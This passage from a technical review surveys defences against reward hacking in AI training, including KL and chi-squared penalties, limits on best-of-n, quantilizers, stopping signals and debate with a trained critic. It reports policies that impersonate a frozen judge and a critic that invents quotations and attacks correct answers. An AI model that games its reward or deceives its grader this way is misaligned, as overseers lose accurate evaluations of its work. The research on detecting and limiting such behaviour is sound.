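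These tasks favoured a frozen model in one respect, because the early rewards were correct. Human ratings and LLM judgements contain mistakes from the start. Opryshko and colleagues' own method, which checks new experiences before the agent learns from them, stayed close to the true-reward result in all seven tasks. But it needs new rewards to check, so a trainer with only a fixed file of ratings cannot use it.

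### What the ratings can't supply

Suppose PRISM's raters had all overvalued hedging. The comparisons in the file would not reveal this error, or any other that all the raters shared. A pessimistic reward model would also overrate hedged answers, and with low uncertainty, because the file contains many of them. Causal pairs could correct the error only if someone had already decided, independently of the ratings, that hedging shouldn't count.

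The trainer also can't use the file to determine the quality of answers unlike those in it, because two reward functions can give every rated item the same score and still differ on other answers. Pessimism is a way to choose which function to act on, but the trainer still doesn't know which is correct. The policy avoids some good answers of unfamiliar kinds along with the exploits, and the trainer can't work out from the ratings how many good answers are lost.

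A trainer also can't tell from the ratings how strong a defence should be. Yang and colleagues compared dropout rates using a stronger judge, and Beigi and colleagues compared values of $\gamma$ using measured sycophancy, answer length and gaming. Without any such measure, a trainer would have to guess these settings. A trainer who can check only a few outcomes may therefore do better to use them to choose the settings than to add them to the training data.

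## Limiting optimisation against a score and deciding when to stop

A trainer who can't improve how a score is calculated can still optimise less hard against it, by keeping the policy near its starting point, selecting less aggressively or stopping earlier. The score is a poor guide to how strict these limits should be, because it often keeps rising while quality falls.

### What a KL penalty allows

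Training with a KL penalty maximises $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[s] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, where $s$ is the score and $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. The best policy is proportional to $\pi_0\,e^{s/\tau}$.

The KL penalty depends only on how the outputs' probabilities change, so a policy can raise its average score with little penalty if a few outputs have enormous scores. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the starting policy's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any average score and any KL limit, however small, some policy reaches that score within that limit. Such a policy behaves normally almost all the time and very rarely produces an output with an enormous score.

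Suppose the scorer's error is independent of quality and, for any $t \ge 1$, a fraction $1/t^3$ of the starting policy's outputs have an error above $t$. The table shows three policies that produce extreme outputs more often than the starting policy.

| Frequency of extreme outputs | Error on those outputs | Gain in average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | above 1,000 | 15 | 0.15 |
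| 1 in 10,000 | above 100,000 | 15 | 0.0024 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | above 10,000,000 | 15 | 0.00003 |

The gain stays at 15 points while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero, and average quality doesn't change. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, a KL divergence of 0.0024 would limit the gain from error to 0.07 points.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises average quality without limit.

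The policies in the table are only some of the many that score well, and the paper doesn't claim that training would find them. Capping each output's score rules these policies out, so a rubric score between 0 and 1 is safe from this particular failure. Capping only the average score doesn't help, because once the average is near the cap, the policy gains more by reducing its KL divergence than by improving.

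The KL penalty can also work as intended. Kwa and colleagues searched for texts that a public reward model scored very highly. The highest-scoring text they found was so improbable under their starting language model that a model writing it in 1% of answers would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the starting model, while raising average reward by less than 0.03.

Optimisers reach an exploit much more easily if the starting policy already writes it occasionally. Mahmoud and colleagues used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 in all their main runs, and exploitation of the weak judge still grew. A heavier penalty might have prevented this, but they didn't compare different weights.

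### Correlated proxies

People usually choose a proxy because it tracks their goal in ordinary behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) formalises this by calling a proxy $r$-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is $r > 0$ over the situations and actions that occur under a base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

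In one of their examples, a few self-driving cars share a simulated motorway with human drivers. When people drive normally, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times. But a policy optimised for average speed blocks the on-ramps, so traffic already on the motorway moves freely while the cars on the ramps stand still.

For any policy $\pi$ that does only things the base policy $\pi_0$ sometimes does, they prove that

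$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{\sigma} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\tilde J(\pi)-\tilde J(\pi_0)}{\tilde\sigma}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here $J$ is the average true reward, $\tilde J$ the average proxy reward, and $\sigma$ and $\tilde\sigma$ their standard deviations under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ is the ratio of new to old probabilities, averaged over the new policy's behaviour, minus one. The bound leads to a training objective that subtracts $\tilde\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}\sqrt{\chi^2}$ from the proxy reward.

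KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it penalises making rare outputs common much less than chi-squared divergence does. If an output's probability rises from one in a thousand to one in ten, the KL divergence is 0.37 and the chi-squared divergence is 9.8. If it rises from one in a million to one in ten, they are 1.06 and about 10,000. For the three policies in the heavy-tailed example, the chi-squared divergence rises from about 100,000 to a billion while the KL divergence falls towards zero.

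To set the penalty, the trainer has to estimate $r$ by measuring the true quality of a sample of the base policy's outputs. The trainer needs this sample only once, which makes the method practical with a fixed score. But if the people or models measuring quality share the scorer's errors, the estimate of $r$ will be too high and the penalty will be too weak. The trainer also has to estimate the chi-squared divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues do this by training a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart.

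The guarantee is very cautious. In the best-of-100 example, score and quality have a correlation of 0.71, and the bound gives the following results.

| Candidates | Chi-squared divergence | Guaranteed change in quality | Actual change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.3 | +0.32 | +0.73 |
| 10 | 4.3 | +0.11 | +1.09 |
| 100 | 49 | −3.5 | +1.77 |

Beyond 12 candidates, the bound no longer guarantees any improvement, although quality keeps rising. The bound must hold for every scorer with the same correlation, including those whose errors fall mainly on the outputs they score highest.

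Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the worst case exactly. If the new policy raises the proxy by $g$ standard deviations, the true reward changes by at least

$$r\,g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$$

standard deviations. With four candidates, this raises the guaranteed gain from 0.32 to 0.39. Both bounds are positive under the same condition, $g^2 > (1-r^2)\chi^2$, so the sharper one doesn't certify any additional policies. It can still change which policy training prefers. The three authors report better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method, as one would expect from a method that optimises the worst case, and also better average results over a wide range of correlations.

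### The stricter penalty in practice

Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties on five tasks. The usual KL penalty compares the actions that two policies choose in each situation. Their version compares how often the policies reach each situation and take each action there. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, with values for the traffic and glucose tasks in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
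|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

For insulin, the main gain comes from comparing the situations that policies lead to, since a KL penalty that did so reached −48.9. A policy that gives slightly too little insulin at each step takes actions similar to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

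A language model that writes a single answer doesn't go on to any later situations, so only the choice of divergence matters. For this task, the chi-squared penalty's advantage over the KL penalty is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. The "true" reward was a larger reward model, which the researchers found a policy could also hack.

The results in the table are also optimistic, because they show each penalty at the weight that gave the highest true reward. A trainer who can't measure true reward can't choose the weight that way, although the new penalty performed well over a wider range of weights than the usual one.

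### How many candidates to draw

For best-of-n, the simplest limit is a smaller $n$. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show what the choice has to balance. For scores and qualities between 0 and 1, best-of-n falls short of a good comparison policy by at most roughly

$$\frac{C}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here $\varepsilon$ is the scorer's root-mean-square error on the starting model's outputs. The coverage $C$ is the average ratio between the probability of an output under the comparison policy and under the starting model, so it is large when good outputs are rare.

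The first term shrinks as more draws make a good output more likely to appear. The second grows because more draws give more chances to pick an overrated output. It has the same form as the worst case that Bakshi and Bose found for planners. The best $n$ is proportional to $(C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$, so it is about 4.6 times as large for a scorer with a tenth of the error. The researchers prove that the loss from large $n$ does reach this size for some scorers. In practice, the trainer rarely knows $C$ or $\varepsilon$, and both differ from prompt to prompt.

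Another option is to estimate the best $n$ from measured quality. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* does this with a single sample of outputs whose true quality is known. If $u$ is an output's rank by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, the average quality under best-of-n is

$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du$$

where $q(u)$ is the average quality at that rank. The same sample therefore gives an estimate for every $n$. But with $n = 100$, half of the weight falls on the top 0.7% of outputs, which is about seven outputs in a sample of a thousand.

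The paper's method looks for a single turning point, based on its theorem that true quality can't have more than one as $n$ grows. This isn't true in general. In the earlier example where one output in a thousand gets 20 undeserved points, quality peaks, falls and then recovers. A trainer should plot the whole curve instead of stopping at the first turning point.

Sometimes the score should get very little weight. In Yu and colleagues' experiments with 512 candidates, penalising unfamiliar answers raised accuracy on school mathematics from 71.5% to 81.1%, but ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar answer achieved 80.3%. On the harder reasoning tasks, picking the most familiar answer achieved 22.1%, compared with 11.0% for combining the reward model's score with the penalty.

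### Picking from the top instead of the very top

A quantilizer, which Laidlaw and colleagues credit to Taylor (2016), picks at random from the highest-scoring fraction of the starting policy's outputs. If that fraction is 1%, no output can become more than 100 times as likely as it was. A harmful output that the starting policy produces once in 10,000 times will then appear at most once in 100.

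In the example with the rare 20-point error, the highest-scoring of 1,000 outputs is flawed about 63% of the time and has an average quality of 1.37. Picking at random from the top ten instead gives a flawed output about 10% of the time and an average quality of about 2.4. The size of the error no longer matters, because the top-scoring output is no more likely to be picked than the tenth.

When errors are harmless, this protection lowers quality, from 2.29 to about 1.9 in the example where quality and error are normally distributed with equal spread. It also fails when flaws are common. If 1% of outputs had the 20-point error, they would fill the top 1%. Kwa and colleagues' theorem about score thresholds applies to this rule, so with heavy-tailed errors, shrinking the fraction eventually brings quality back to that of a random output.

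Huang, Block and colleagues propose a smoother rule, which is the exact optimum under a chi-squared penalty:

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\max\left(0,\ \frac{s(x,y)-\lambda(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

The constant $\lambda(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one, and $\beta$ sets the level of caution. An output's weight grows linearly with its score, rather than exponentially as it does under a KL penalty. With $\beta = 0.02$, an undeserved score increase of 0.1 adds 5 to the weight, whereas under a KL penalty with $\tau = 0.02$ it multiplies the weight by 148.

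Drawing more candidates only makes the approximation to this rule more accurate, so the quality guarantee doesn't weaken as $n$ grows. In tests on school mathematics, the method's accuracy held up with more candidates, while best-of-n's declined. The ideal $\beta$ still depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon$.

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tested soft selection on a simulated robot arm. The arm's policy proposes up to 75 short sequences of actions, and a simulator predicts the result of each and scores it for safety and progress. Soft selection then draws one of these sequences, with a probability that rises exponentially with its score. The researchers deliberately added errors to the simulator, for example by making the simulated arm respond too strongly to commands.

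Across all 60 tasks, increasing the number of candidates from one to 75 raised the share completed safely from 43.8% to 49.8% with a perfect simulator, and to 47.0% on average with the faulty ones. However, results worsened on some groups of tasks. In one group involving people, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75.

When the simulated arm responded too weakly, soft selection raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0%. That is higher than the rate achieved by always taking the top candidate with a perfect simulator, so avoiding simulator errors can't fully explain the gain. One possible reason is that the score covers only the next five control steps, so even a perfect simulator's score is a proxy for finishing the task safely. With noise in the predicted positions of objects, soft selection gained only 1.3 points. The researchers also chose the best softness setting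 using the same tasks on which they report results.

### A stopping signal from the policy itself

In Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric experiments, the training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it gave no useful signal for stopping. An exposure audit can predict the first exploit but not when the harm will outweigh the gains. The researchers propose a measure that uses no outside grader, the self-internalisation gap:

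$$\Delta = \text{average of }\big[\ell(o\mid \text{prompt}) - \ell(o\mid \text{prompt and rubric})\big]$$

The policy first writes answers, $o$, with the rubric in its instructions. For each answer, $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token that the same policy assigns to it, computed once without the rubric and once with it. If the average is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3. The gap rises towards zero as the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric.

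In each of the four main runs, the gap followed the reference panel's score closely, with a correlation between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 training steps of each other. The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because any two curves that rise quickly and then flatten correlate highly. The timing of the peaks is better evidence, but only in the runs with the weak judge, because with the strong judge every measure peaked near the end.

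Results from two larger policies trained with the weak judge give some further support. For the 14-billion-parameter policy, the gap and the panel's score both peaked at step 200. For the 32-billion-parameter policy, the gap peaked at step 325 and the panel's score at step 400. Across the three sizes of medical policy, stopping at the gap's peak gave a panel score at most 0.13% below its highest value, compared with 0.45 to 1.81% below for stopping at the training judge's peak. Stopping late therefore lowered the panel's score only slightly in these runs. Each setting had only one training run.

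The gap could also rise because the answers written with the rubric got worse. The panel's scores for those answers stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science, which rules out that explanation for the weak-judge runs.

The table compares the gap with other checks, using 300 prompts at each checkpoint.

| Check | Cost | Independent of the training judge | Independent of the rubric |
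|---|---|---|---|
| Self-internalisation gap | 3,000 answers from the policy, no outside grader | Yes, it uses no judge | No |
| Panel with the rubric | 900 gradings by frontier models | Except for shared errors | No |
| Panel without the rubric | Comparisons by frontier models, in both orders | Except for shared errors | Yes |
| Real outcomes | Low for mathematics, often high and slow elsewhere | Yes | Yes |

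The last column matters most. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept improving until the final checkpoint, even though the panel, which judged without the rubric, usually preferred the untrained model. A trainer who relied on the gap would have kept training a policy that was already worse than its starting point. Computing the gap also requires a rubric and access to the policy's probabilities, so it can't be used with a translation metric or a table of ESG ratings.

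The panel is also an imperfect reference. Its members scored 79 to 81 out of 100 on a standard measure of agreement with medical and scientific experts, compared with 75 to 76 for the weak judge.

### When a check becomes part of the selection

Choosing the checkpoint that scores best on a check brings back the winner's curse. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good and the check has random errors with a standard deviation of one point. The top-scoring checkpoint will then score 1.87 points too high on average. If the trainer also compares ten training settings, there are 200 checkpoints to choose from, and the average overestimate grows to 2.75 points.

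Scoring the chosen policy on new prompts removes the part of its score that came from luck on the old ones. But the same judge can repeat its mistakes on the new prompts, so the trainer also needs a different kind of evidence. Wahi likewise recommends keeping some evidence of quality independent of the score being optimised. With two checks, the trainer can use one to choose the checkpoint and the other only to measure the result.

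Adding a check to the reward puts the check under much more optimisation pressure. If a trainer rewarded a small self-internalisation gap, for example, the policy could close the gap by ignoring the rubric even when its instructions included it. The panel's scores ruled that out in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, but their training did not reward closing the gap.

Khattar and colleagues used a safety check as a filter, discarding every candidate that the simulator predicted to be unsafe and choosing the remaining one with the best progress score. With noise in the predicted positions, the number of decisions in which an unsafe action passed the check and was chosen rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75, on the same saved situations.

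Part of the increase may arise because the count leaves out situations where no candidate passed. Those situations are rarer when there are more candidates, so the count then covers more decisions. But the main explanation is still plausible, since an unsafe action that the simulator misses may look like faster progress. If so, choosing the candidate with the best progress score favours unsafe actions that the check wrongly passed.

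### Adding a critic to a frozen judge

Developers can also give a frozen judge better information. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* by training a critic alongside the policy. The judge's weights stay fixed, but the critic can learn to point out new exploits as they appear.

The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The policy played two roles. As Alice, it solved a competition-style mathematics problem, and as Bob, it read Alice's solution and wrote a critique. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. The researchers used the true answers only to measure accuracy. After training, users would see only Alice's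 first answer.

Without a critic, the policy's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. These appeared in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In a blog post that shares the paper's title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that a single policy learned to exploit the judge in every set-up they tried. They suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward will find its flaws unless training includes something to prevent this.

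| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the true answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak after reaching it, so the exact stopping point mattered much less, which is the more useful result for someone without true answers.

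Some of that stability may come from gentler training. For debate, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and trained Alice on only half of each batch, so at any given step the policy had been optimised less against the judge. Slower training doesn't easily explain why the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for so much longer, but a comparison with a single policy trained equally slowly would help to separate its effect from that of debate.

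The critic had to keep learning, because a frozen critic did no better than no critic in preliminary experiments. Two other changes also failed. When the judge compared two solutions instead of grading one, the policy exploited it faster, and making the policy write numbered steps led to a lower peak and a rapid decline.

Bob's reward comes from the same frozen judge, so Bob can exploit it too. Without a limit on length, Bob won almost every debate with long critiques, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. With limits, Bob learned to point out real gaps, but also to complain about ambiguous wording and use bold text and capitals. Bob was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but training on the reward led it to attack them anyway.

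The researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its replies to 50 words. Bob then often invented quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge accepted them as real. Letting Alice write a rebuttal brought accuracy almost back to the level of debate with the normal judge, where a rebuttal made no difference.

The results may not carry over to tasks where nobody can define a correct answer, because a judge may find it harder to tell a sound argument from a persuasive one. Kenton and colleagues also describe a parallel study by Wells and colleagues (2026), which used an easier set of mathematics problems. Accuracy rose in that study too, but the critic learned to fool the judge with false objections. Debate also takes more training steps and works only with a scorer that can follow an argument, which excludes translation metrics and tables of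 company ratings.
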